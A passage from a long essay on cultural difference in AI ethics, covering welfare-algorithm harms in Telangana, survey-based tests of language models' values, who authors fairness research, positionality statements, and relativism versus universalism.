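Foreign ethical concepts can explain little of the harm in Telangana. An Indian company, Posidex Technologies, runs the software for an Indian state, and a rule against giving free food to car owners would make sense to people in most countries. But the state police first used the software to identify criminals, and it was later used to decide who gets free food. A rough match between two names can be useful to a detective who will check it, but it is a poor reason to stop a family's food.

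Rich Western countries have made similar mistakes with systems they designed themselves. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual incomes, and used these estimates to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. It continued for about four years despite a free press and independent courts. Strong institutions therefore do not always prevent such failures, but they can help to repair them. Australia refunded the money, and a royal commission investigated the scheme.

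Institutions were weaker in Telangana. The state cancelled families' food cards without notice or a hearing, though a court eventually ordered checks. Amnesty International (2024) says that a lack of regulation and transparency makes the effects of such systems extremely hard to investigate. Poverty made each error more serious, because a family that depends on subsidized food cannot wait years for a court ruling.

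Accurate data can also do harm. Sambasivan and colleagues describe trackers with cameras and microphones that Dalit sanitation workers had to wear in cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur. Some women avoided going to the toilet because they feared the camera would record them. The experts blamed the power the trackers gave to supervisors from dominant castes, and better data would only have increased that power.

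In the handful of cases here, bad records and officials who acted on them without a hearing appear to have done more damage than imported ideas of fairness. A letter telling Bee that the state believed her husband owned a car, with time to reply, would have helped her more than a better fairness metric. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, however. Foreign concepts probably matter more for whether anyone notices a harm. An auditor who uses American categories, for example, could miss caste.

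### Testing language models with surveys

Foreign values are a more direct concern with language models, because one company can supply the same model to users worldwide, who may ask it about God, marriage or government. Researchers test a model's values by asking it questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which has run in more than 90 countries since 1981.

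Early tests found that models leaned towards Western opinion. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues built a standard test from the World Values Survey and polls by the Pew Research Center. They also found that asking a model to answer for another country could produce stereotyped justifications. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study of five GPT models by Yan Tao and colleagues. The models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries.

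#### How a score works

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measure whether naming a country moves a model's answer closer to the answers people there gave. Their main score is

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the distribution of human answers, B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R is its answer to the prompt being tested, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model closer to the country.

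For questions with ordered answers, d is the Wasserstein distance. When the model gives a single answer, d is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. Suppose 40% of people in a country strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree.

| Model's answer | Average steps from people's answers | Distance |
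|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Agree | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Disagree | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Strongly disagree | 2.0 | 0.67 |

If the model answers "disagree" when the prompt names no country and "agree" when it names this one, its directional alignment is 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13. No single answer brings the distance to zero, because people in the country disagree with each other. The median answer, "agree", scores best, although 70% of the country chose something else.

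#### Four ways to mention a country

Wedgwood and colleagues asked four leading models 101 questions in 13 combinations of language and country, using four types of prompt. One only used the local language. The others added "I am from Kenya" (or another country), "Answer as if you are from Kenya", or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" The table gives the average directional alignment.

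| | Language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if..." | "How do you think..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language helped little and moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, whose three country prompts scored almost the same. But the best prompt cut GPT-5.4's distance by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, for the reason given in the example. Gemini's slightly higher score is less impressive because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

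The models improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where their usual answers needed only small corrections. Asking Qwen to predict answers in those three countries made it less accurate. All four models adjusted best on religion and did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

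The results give little support to the idea that each region should build its own model. Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved away from Arab opinion when asked to predict it, while all four general models moved closer. Airavata, built for Hindi, did about as well as Claude on India but much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared small models from the United States, Poland and China. None was most accurate about its home country, and the Chinese model had the worst result in the study when it answered for Chinese people.

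### Closer to the majority, with less variety

Developers can also train a model on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer as other respondents, described in the prompt by country, sex, age, social class, education and other traits.

After training, every model matched the people it was imitating more closely, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but its answers for people from different countries also became much more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart the answers were between countries, on a scale where 0 means identical. Real people's answers scored 37.9, while the models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

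That measure compares countries, so it doesn't directly show how disagreement within each one changed. Counting the different answers to each question does show this. Real respondents gave an average of 3.6, while the trained models gave between 1.1 and 1.7. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer loses the differences within countries as well as between them.

The answer the trained models shared was not always the most popular one among respondents. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models settled on a safe answer, close to most human answers. This explanation is doubtful because, by the paper's formula, "trust somewhat" would have been closer to the human answers on average, with a similarity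 of about 0.79 compared with 0.74.

These small models were trained on responses from few people using one method, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Training can also move an error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American, and reduced its measured bias by 17%. Afterwards, the five worst-represented groups were all elderly Chinese people.

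### Models that miss cultural change

A model can be right about a country but out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with surveys of 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. The researchers asked each model to estimate what share of the population would choose each option, which avoided the problem with single answers.

They used ten survey items to place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance, participation and self-expression. For each item, they took the country's average answer, subtracted the average for all respondents, and divided by the standard deviation. A country's position on an axis is the mean of its results for the items on that axis. They calculated the models' positions in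 the same way, so the error is the distance between a model's position and a country's.

The average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 when the prompt named a country, and between 0.49 and 0.62 when it did not. The typical country is 0.40 from the centre of the map, so the models could tell countries apart quite well when the prompt named one. Their largest error was for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Scarce training data does not obviously explain this, since most of these places have languages with plenty of text online.

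The models were less accurate about how countries had changed. When the prompt gave no date, their answers about a country best matched a survey older than the latest one, by an average of 4.5 years (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 7 years (Claude Opus 4.8). These lags are approximate because the surveys are several years apart. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the change. Six countries, including India and Japan, had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced these reversals in 4 of 24 cases.

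Naming the survey year in the prompt barely helped. The models may contain more historical information than this kind of question brings out, but a user who asks about Indonesian values is likely to get an older and more static picture than the surveys support. Arthur Kleinman's objection to treating culture as a fixed list of traits therefore applies to these models.

### Country as one influence among several

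Almost all of these tests compare countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked whether other differences matter as much. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and compared each person's answers with those of ten models. For one question, the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

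and a person's overall score is the average across all the questions.

Agreement with the models was highest among Swedes and lowest among Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09. It was also higher among people who were richer, better educated or less religious. The difference was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who lived comfortably on their income and those who found it very difficult to live on theirs. Earlier studies found a Western tilt between countries, and these results show a similar tilt within Europe towards people who are better off.

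Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores. Fifteen personal characteristics together, including age, income, education and religion, explained a similar amount. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. Wightman and colleagues also reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people, and the gaps between countries hardly shrank. Country therefore matters in its own right, but most of the variation remains unexplained even after accounting for country and all fifteen characteristics.

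The result depended on the questions. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much respondents resemble someone with a particular trait. The full set also included political topics such as climate change, gay rights and the EU, where national media and party politics may have more influence.

A model can also score high by avoiding strong positions. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is never more than five points away from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, at 0.745 and 0.708, and Wightman and colleagues single out both for tending to choose the middle.

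### Why matching opinion is not the same as acting ethically

Wedgwood and colleagues call their benchmark "descriptive rather than normative". This distinction matters for the benchmark's question about which groups people would not want as neighbours. If most people in a country would reject immigrants, a model scores higher by rejecting them too. Treating that higher score as an ethical improvement would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is", the mistake that Brey warned about.

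Whether a model should reproduce local opinion depends on what someone wants from it. A charity planning a campaign in Jordan needs an accurate forecast of what Jordanians think. But a woman who wants to buy a delivery van and asks a chatbot whether to start a business isn't asking what the average person in her country thinks of working women. If the developer has trained the chatbot to match average opinion, it may discourage her because other people would. She could also hold minority views, which Wightman and colleagues warn disappear when researchers reduce a country to its majority.

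One objection is that the chatbot has to answer somehow, and its usual answers already resemble those of richer and more Western people, so leaving them alone favours that group. This is a good reason to test models, since a developer cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed. It is a weaker reason to make the national average the target, because the chatbot would then defer to a different group. The chatbot could instead explain the main views and help her think through her own reasons, but doing so would not raise any of these scores.

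The tests also cover only stated opinions. Survey answers may not mean the same thing in every country, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in ordinary use. The tests would not have caught the failures in India either, because a system could match Indian opinion on all 101 questions and still confuse Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali.

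## Who does AI ethics research, and how their position shapes it

Most of the researchers who decide how to test AI systems for fairness and whose data to use work in a few rich countries, mainly the United States, and most of their data describe Americans. There is less evidence on whether other researchers would have reached different conclusions.

### Whose data researchers use

Septiandri and colleagues examined all 416 papers from the first five years (2018–2022) of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main conference. They analysed the 128 that used data about people and clearly reported the number of people and their countries. Of these, 108 (84%) used data only on people from Western countries, nine only on people from elsewhere, and 11 on both. In 63% of the 128 papers, all the people studied were American.

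Most of these people never took part in a study. Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets, and researchers often used the same few. Twenty-three papers used Adult, a set of US census records; 21 used records of criminal defendants in Florida; and 13 used a set of 1,000 German credit applicants.

Septiandri and colleagues counted everyone in a dataset once for each paper that used it, so the 1,000 German applicants became 13,000 of the 15,750 German participants in the whole count. They did this to show how heavily the field depends on a few datasets, but it also inflates the American share of all participants (93.6%), because the largest of the popular datasets are American. The 84% and 63% figures are based on counts of papers, so they don't have this problem.

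Septiandri and colleagues decided which countries were Western using a classification by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued that cultural differences are the main cause of conflict in the world. Huntington traced Western civilization to ancient Greece and Rome and associated it with Christianity, the Latin alphabet and democracy. His scheme counts Turkey as non-Western despite its Latin alphabet and NATO membership, and Japan and South Korea as non-Western although both are rich democracies. Septiandri and colleagues concede that dividing the world into civilizations oversimplifies it. The choice of classification makes little difference to their main finding, because the 63% of papers that used only Americans can be counted without it.

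Population size explains little of this. Americans appeared in 106 of the papers and Indians in eight. Relative to population, Americans appeared almost 11 times as often as they would if researchers had spread their attention evenly across the world, and Indians a fifth as often. (Small countries can distort this measure, and Iceland came top with a single paper.)

The count is incomplete. The team emailed the owners of 42 datasets for missing details and received 19 replies, but still could not establish the country for nine of those 19. The proportions may also have changed as the conference has grown. It accepted 218 papers in 2025, more than half the total for its first five years (FAccT, 2025).

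### Who writes the papers

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) counted authors instead of participants. They collected 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 or later, and recorded where the authors worked. They counted first authors separately because the first author has usually led the research.

| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with the first author there | Share of all 692 papers led from there |
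|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 48.7% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 6.8% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 5.6% |
| India | 25 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 27 | 18 | 2.6% |

Shrestha and colleagues summarize this inequality with a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every country led the same number of papers and 1 if one country led them all. It was 0.78 across the 52 countries that contributed. Like the equal number metric, the coefficient ignores population, so one paper each from India and Iceland would count as perfect equality.

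American researchers led 58.3% of the 319 papers on general definitions and methods of fairness, their highest share in any area. Researchers in China led only 1.3% of these papers, but about 17% of those on language models. Health research was the most international area, and even there Americans led 45% of the papers. Countries outside the West also had few partners. The most common partnership was between the United States and Britain, with 29 joint papers, and researchers in China worked mostly with American and British researchers.

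Shrestha and colleagues are most concerned about the general papers, because people who work on hiring, medicine or lending borrow definitions from them and may spread any local assumptions those definitions contain. This is plausible, and the American four-fifths rule entered fairness software in much this way. But their study shows only that the general papers attract the most citations and share vocabulary with the other areas. They didn't trace any definition from a general paper to its use in a hospital or bank.

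The United States published the most papers, but its median paper had 13 citations, compared with 21 for Canada and 19 for Austria. Across 11 countries, the researchers found no significant link between the number of papers and the median number of citations, though 11 countries are too few to rule one out. A few papers were cited far more than the rest. The median paper in the whole collection had nine citations, while the mean was 93.5.

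### What the counts leave out

Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases, so they cannot fully distinguish a shortage of research from limited database coverage. They expect that a wider search would reduce the imbalance without reversing it. This is probably right for the poorest countries but less certain for China, where scholars can publish on the ethics and law of AI in many Chinese journals. Philosophers and lawyers who write in Japanese or Spanish are also easy to miss, since they have national readerships and less reason than computer scientists to publish in English.

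The search terms may have narrowed the results too. The basic search combined "bias" and "decision-making" with "artificial intelligence" and "systems", and every paper had to focus explicitly on AI bias. The experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* talked about fairness mostly as a matter of who can use AI. For example, a Kenyan study of people who have no chatbot in Swahili might not have matched the search, because it would probably not mention biased decisions. The count therefore measures who contributes to a discussion of AI bias that American researchers largely started, and may miss people who study other questions of fairness, such as access.

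An author's workplace doesn't reveal their viewpoint either. Septiandri and colleagues all come from outside Britain, but they wrote their paper at a laboratory in Cambridge, England, so their own method would count all four as British. Tek Raj Chhetri, who co-wrote *Whose fairness?*, works at both a research centre in Nepal and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study by Sambasivan and colleagues, which did much to bring caste into fairness research, came from an American company. Conversely, Septiandri and colleagues point out that a study can draw its participants from outside the West and still rely heavily on Western methods and interpretations.

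### How position could shape the research

Researchers often study the people and laws nearest to them. Septiandri and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, which found that 81% of papers studied participants from the country where the authors worked. Their own analysis of FAccT found no clear link of this kind, since papers with authors from several countries did not study significantly less rich or less educated populations than single-country papers. But only 32 papers had authors from more than one country, and the test could not show whether Americans in particular choose American data. A student in Nairobi may also choose American data because it is free and reviewers will compare the results with earlier work on the same dataset.

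The most direct evidence that national categories affect the content of research concerns race. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) analysed how 60 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020 defined race. Governments used to define racial categories through censuses, policies and anti-discrimination law, and the categories in the papers often resembled those in American law. Yet Abdu and colleagues concluded that the habits of academic computer science mattered just as much. For instance, a researcher might merge several small groups because the algorithm works better with two large ones. Few papers explained their choice of categories, and fewer still justified it. Some of what looks like an American outlook may therefore be a professional one that computer scientists in Beijing or Bangalore could share.

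Nationality also may not explain which questions researchers ask. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed four years of papers from two large conferences, FAccT and AI, Ethics, and Society. They checked whether each paper discussed a concrete use of AI or people's experience of it, whether it considered groups that AI harms, and whether it named those groups. They found that most papers were well-intentioned but treated harm to marginalized people superficially. The review shows that researchers neglected certain questions, but it doesn't show that nationality was the reason, since a preference for general theories over particular cases is common in computer science and philosophy everywhere.

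#### Reviewers and funders

Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics, including researchers in Brazil, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Namibia and South Africa. One interviewee, whom they call Gabriela, said that she always has to explain why a study of her Latin American country matters to anyone else, while American researchers rarely mention that their work is about the United States. She compared this to web addresses: "They just say .com and that's the U.S." A scholar based in North America thought the problem was easing. He said reviewers used to ask him to add "in South Africa" to his titles but no longer do.

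Conferences reinforce some of these pressures. FAccT requires papers to be in English, although for 2024 its organizers especially welcomed work grounded in regions that seldom feature there. All seven general and program chairs listed for 2026 worked for universities, institutes or a company in Canada, the United States or Britain. The chairs' influence is limited because they leave most decisions to the reviewers. In 2025, however, the program chairs had to look closely at 150 of the 812 submissions because reviewers had not clearly agreed on them. A bias towards familiar topics could have affected those decisions, but nobody has tested whether it did.

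Funding also shapes research. Ayanda, an academic in South Africa, told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that researchers who depend on large technology companies want to keep them happy, and that development agencies also expect projects to match their priorities. Ayanda thought a local funder of research on AI and climate might focus more on helping communities and less on cutting emissions, since Africa is not among the largest emitters. An Ethiopian researcher described a group in Mali that had built translation software with data from its own communities. He said a fund for this kind of work turned the group down, and a researcher from London then got money from the Gates Foundation to collect the data. These are individual accounts, and the interviewers did not hear from the funders.

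Corporate money also creates conflicts of interest within rich countries. Pymetrics, the company from the first section, paid for a university audit of its hiring software that FAccT published in 2021. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, drew on this case to argue that the field had to confront industry influence. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), people involved in the conference also wanted it to be more open about its relations with industry. In the general fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues studied, Google had the largest share of contributions among the leading institutions, at 18.6%, though only 9.6% when they counted first authors. An author's employer may therefore matter as much as their country.

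### Whose judgements the datasets match

NLPositionality, the 2023 study by Sebastin Santy and colleagues that listed the choices behind language datasets, also tested whether those choices have a detectable effect. The researchers took 600 short texts from two datasets. One dataset records whether people find everyday actions socially acceptable, and the other records whether a statement is hateful. Volunteers then judged the texts again on a website, giving 16,299 judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries.

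For each text, the researchers averaged the judgements of each group of volunteers, such as people with a university degree. They then measured how closely each group's averages correlated with the original labels and with the output of several AI models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The datasets and models matched Western, white, younger and university-educated people best. Non-binary people and people whose first language was not English were among the groups they matched worst.

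This study comes closer than any count of authors to showing that a narrow group of people has affected the results. A company that used such a model to remove comments would follow some people's sense of what is hateful more than others'. But the study tested the data, not the researchers who built them. Mostly paid online workers supplied the original labels, and they could have come from a different country than the researchers.

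The volunteers were not typical of their countries either. They had internet access, read English and chose to take part, so the real differences between countries may be larger than the study detected. A label also isn't correct just because it closely matches a group's views. If one group often uses a slur and another is its target, a good dataset might need to match the second group better, whichever is larger. The comparisons of language models with national surveys have the same limit.

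### Statements of position

The field's main response has been the positionality statement, in which authors briefly describe their own background. FAccT strongly encouraged authors to include one in papers for its 2024 conference, and offered an extra page to those who also discussed the ethical problems they had faced and the harm that publication might do. ACM RESPECT, a conference run by the same professional society, requires positionality statements because its organizers hold that all knowledge is socially situated.

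*Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reviews every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. The number of statements rose dramatically in 2024 because researchers were encouraged to write them. Some statements were thoughtful. Others listed aspects of the researchers' identity without discussing how these might have affected the research, and researchers who worked in industry seldom considered what that might mean for their research. Some used their identity to excuse their choices of method. For example, a team might say it studied only Americans because its members are American, when it could have recruited other people.

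Schroeder and colleagues worry most about how readers interpret a list of an author's identities that comes without explanation. A reader who learns only that an author is a Muslim woman from Indonesia has to guess how this affected the research, and will probably guess from stereotypes. A practice meant to make people think harder about identity could then lead them to think less carefully about it.

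Researchers in neighbouring fields have found similar problems. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) reviewed 88 papers, and only 23% of them included a positionality statement, according to *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024). Most did not discuss how the researchers' position might have affected the work. *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, by Singh, Dechant and colleagues, reviewed 11 years of positionality statements at CHI, surveyed 75 researchers, and found that people often treat the statements as a formality.

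FAccT has not made the practice compulsory. Its guide for the 2027 conference (FAccT, 2026) allows authors to include a statement, but they must leave it out of the version sent to reviewers if it could identify them. Reviewers therefore often won't see the statement and can't use it to judge the paper. The guide does require every author to state whether they used generative AI in writing.

#### Whether statements reinforce hierarchy

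Gani and Khan (2024) go further in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality* and argue that the statements can do harm. Both study international relations, where the practice is also spreading. According to them, supporters claim that the statements make research more accurate by revealing bias, make researchers answer for their assumptions, reduce the imbalance of power between researchers and the people they study, and make room for more voices.

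Gani and Khan reply that anthropologists took up the practice in the 1970s to help white Western researchers study other peoples more ethically. It was therefore based on the assumption that the researcher was white and the subject was not, and in their view it still is. They argue that confessing privilege makes a white researcher more credible by showing self-awareness, and relieves guilt without changing anything. They add that it also reminds everyone who has the higher status, which can reassert the researcher's authority over people of colour, particularly women.

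Gani and Khan object to the public declaration, not to researchers examining their own assumptions. They want more of that self-examination when it changes what researchers do. They also want to support students from marginalized groups who feel pressure to write a declaration and would prefer to refuse.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than the claim about credibility. A practice can outgrow its origins, and many authors at FAccT who write statements today are not white Westerners studying someone else. Septiandri and colleagues, for example, confess no privilege in their statement and mostly list countries and professional backgrounds. Researchers could test the claim about credibility by showing readers the same paper with and without a confession of privilege and asking how much they trust it. Gani and Khan rely on the experiences of scholars of colour, including their own.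 This is good evidence that some people find the statements demeaning, but it can't show how common that reaction is.

*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in a psychology journal, rejects the statements for nearly opposite reasons. It argues that they are not needed to reduce bias and cannot be credible, because the biases that affect researchers' work will also affect how they describe themselves. The credibility argument is too broad. People may misjudge how their upbringing affects them, but they can accurately report who pays their salary or which languages they speak.

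#### The defence

Defenders mostly agree that a list of identities is not enough. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023), whose advice FAccT recommended to authors in 2024, argues that researchers rely on assumptions shaped by their values, training and experience, and that readers can interpret the work better if they know about these. It says authors need not disclose their race, sexuality or anything else that might count against them. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* similarly warns that disclosure may hurt marginalized researchers most. It adds that a statement provides context, not legitimacy. This partly answers Gani and Khan, although readers may give authors the extra credit anyway.

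*Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research* draws on the reflections of engineering education researchers to list six things that position can affect: the topic, the researcher's ideas about what exists, their ideas about what people can know, the methods, relations with participants, and how the researcher communicates the results. Wonkhe's *positionality statements are relevant for all research* extends the case to quantitative research, since openness about assumptions helps readers see how different ones might have led to a different conclusion. For example, a study that measures fairness by demographic parity could reach a different conclusion from one that uses equal opportunity.

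Suppose a team in California studies an Indian bank that uses the loan model from the van example. The team could write that two of its members are Indian men and one is an American woman. They could instead write that none of them speaks Telugu, that they therefore interviewed only English-speaking bank staff and no rejected applicants, and that their employer sells credit software. Readers would learn much more from the second statement about what the study may have missed, even though it leaves out the researchers' race and sex.

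The second version consists largely of a limitation and a conflict of interest, and papers already have places for both. FAccT's guide, for example, has a separate section for competing interests. But a positionality statement can also explain why the team chose its question. If the members thought of unfair lending as a difference in approval rates between men and women because they had learned to measure it that way, no other section would normally mention this.

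Even an excellent statement on every paper would not change the counts. Septiandri and colleagues recommend more direct measures. They want FAccT to require authors to report where their participants come from, to seek out authors from more countries, and to train researchers in recruiting people abroad. They also suggest a form of speed dating, in which attendees would sit at random tables for five minutes to find new collaborators. Reporting participants' countries would be easy to check and would fill the gap that forced the team to email 42 dataset owners. It would not make anyone collect different data, but an author who has to write "all participants were American" may be slower to draw conclusions about people in general.

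### The "Global South" and its elites

If too few researchers come from outside the West, one remedy is to include more people from the "Global South". The American activist Carl Oglesby used this term in 1969 in an article against the Vietnam War, and it later spread as a politer alternative to "Third World" and "developing countries". Radiya-Dixit and Christin asked their 20 interviewees what the term meant. Some defined it by geography, some by income and some by a history of colonial rule.

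Interviewees mainly complained that the term "Global South" groups very different countries together. Palesa, who works for a government research organization in South Africa, said that China presents itself as a fellow member of the Global South while using its strength to shape Africa's internet infrastructure. Hakim, an Ethiopian based in Europe, described a panel on which the host kept asking him about AI regulation in Africa, as if more than 50 countries had one policy. Interviewees also said that people use the term to mean backward in technology and law, to suggest that the population cannot understand AI, or to describe a market for richer countries' products, which one interviewee called "technology garbage".

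Most of the interviewees still use the term. Radiya-Dixit and Christin searched their online writing and found it in the work of 18 out of 20, only two of whom openly criticized it. Several said that Western reviewers and audiences pay more attention to work with a familiar label. Some preferred "Majority World", which emphasizes that most of the world's people live there. Palesa replied that its users are mainly scholars who have moved to the North. Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that any replacement would stay free of the old associations for long, and they advise writers to name the country or community they mean.

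The interviews were in English, and 15 of the 20 interviewees had doctorates, so they cannot represent opinion in the countries concerned. Radiya-Dixit and Christin, who are both at Stanford, included a positionality statement that does some of what Schroeder and colleagues ask for. According to the statement, interviewees probably saw Radiya-Dixit, the child of South Asian immigrants to the United States, as a brown person, and they seemed fairly open in criticizing American conferences. The statement adds that caste privilege and a place at a wealthy American university may also have affected what people were willing to say, but a reader can't tell in which direction.

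Counts by country can't detect differences within a country, such as caste. Carmo, a Black Brazilian interviewee, said that in some settings "Global South" means white elites from São Paulo or Cape Town, and that Black Brazilians are often closer in experience to lower-caste Indians than to those elites. Another Brazilian, Diego, recalled that police used face recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana and arrested people unlawfully. Commentators blamed the police for using the wrong database and said they should learn from American forces. Diego thought the problem was the technology and the decision to give it to the police. He found the commentators' attitude more intense among Brazil's elites than abroad.

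Telangana's food cards are a clearer case because both the officials and the software company were Indian. A conference that wanted more Indian authors could easily fill the places with engineers from dominant castes, who are more likely to have the degrees, the English and the money to travel. This would lower the American share of papers, but the sanitation workers who had to wear cameras might still have nobody to represent them.

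## Whether cultural difference justifies different ethical standards

Suppose the woman who wants a loan for a delivery van is married, and the bank's software turns down any married woman whose husband has not approved the loan. Most people in her country think this rule is right. Anyone who objects to it or defends it has to explain whether the majority view settles the matter, and why. Philosophers offer four main answers: relativism, human-rights universalism, ethical pluralism and overlapping consensus.

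### Relativism

Relativists hold that a moral standard binds only people whose culture accepts it. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), the core of their reasoning is that people would probably judge as members of another culture do if they had grown up with its assumptions and priorities, so they should not fault those members for judging differently. A relativist would conclude that the bank's rule is right in the applicant's country, even if it would be wrong elsewhere.

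The conclusion also needs the premise that people who are not at fault can't be mistaken, which is false of ordinary facts. Anyone raised in medieval Europe would probably have thought that the sun went round the earth, and their upbringing excuses the belief without making it true. A relativist can reply that there are no independent moral facts to be wrong about, but then the argument depends on that claim, and the point about upbringing adds little.

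Relativism appeals to people because it seems tolerant, but Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, points out that a consistent relativist has to tolerate imperialism and genocide too. Relativism also makes it hard to say that reformers are right. Until 1965, married women in France could not open a bank account without their husbands' consent. If majority opinion makes such a rule right, the women who campaigned against it were wrong until they had persuaded enough people. Some philosophers defend a milder relativism, close to pluralism, in which human needs rule out many moralities but leave more than one acceptable.

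### Human rights

The universalist argument starts from interests that all people share, such as physical security, health and education. Some of these matter enough to give other people a duty to respect them. AI can threaten these interests anywhere, so the duty applies wherever someone builds or uses it. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that human rights should guide the choice of values for AI systems. On this view, the bank's rule is wrong in every country, since it denies a woman equal treatment because of her sex and marriage.

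Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that rights leave out much, including some collective goods and the value of non-human life. They claim only that rights cover the most serious wrongs, so an AI system that respects rights could still be unethical in other ways. They answer relativists with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality". Donnelly presents rights as a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to people nearly everywhere, so rights don't have to be timeless.

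The drafting committee for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. In 1948, 48 states voted for the declaration, none voted against, and eight abstained. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because of the article on marriage. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote, though many African states later endorsed the declaration.

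Rights are also less specific than they look. A right to equal treatment, for example, does not determine which of the four fairness metrics an employer should use. This supports Canca's (2019) objection, in *AI & Global Governance*, to replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* raises a similar problem about dignity, one of the declaration's foundations, which has Western and Christian roots and more than one meaning. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, notes that people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

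### Ethical pluralism

Ess defends a position between these two, which he calls *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one". He argues that societies can share a general norm, but how they apply it depends on their history, language and institutions, so two societies can apply it differently without either being wrong. A pluralist might accept a rule that both spouses must approve large debts, as one way of protecting a household. The bank's rule is much harder to present as a local version of equal respect, because it gives only the husband a veto.

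The "one" is hard to identify. Aristotle, from whom Ess takes the idea, found it in a fixed human purpose, which few philosophers now accept. Ess describes two attempts to replace it. Soraj Hongladarom looks to the social reality that people share at a given time. He observes that Thai views of privacy are moving closer to Western ones and attributes this largely to young Thais who want a more equal society. Rockwell Clancy treats China's social credit system and Western privacy protections as different ways to make a large society function.

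Clancy's version is too permissive because a government can describe almost any policy, including mass surveillance, as a way to make a large society function. Pluralists need another limit, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests values that recur across cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to act for oneself. It concedes that when values directly conflict, designing an AI system means making a moral choice.

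Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a stricter limit on adapting AI to local values. They want developers to make AI as competent as possible while keeping it factually accurate, honest and lawful, and to adapt it to local values only where those requirements allow. Under their proposal, a chatbot would refuse to help arrange a bribe, even where bribes are routine.

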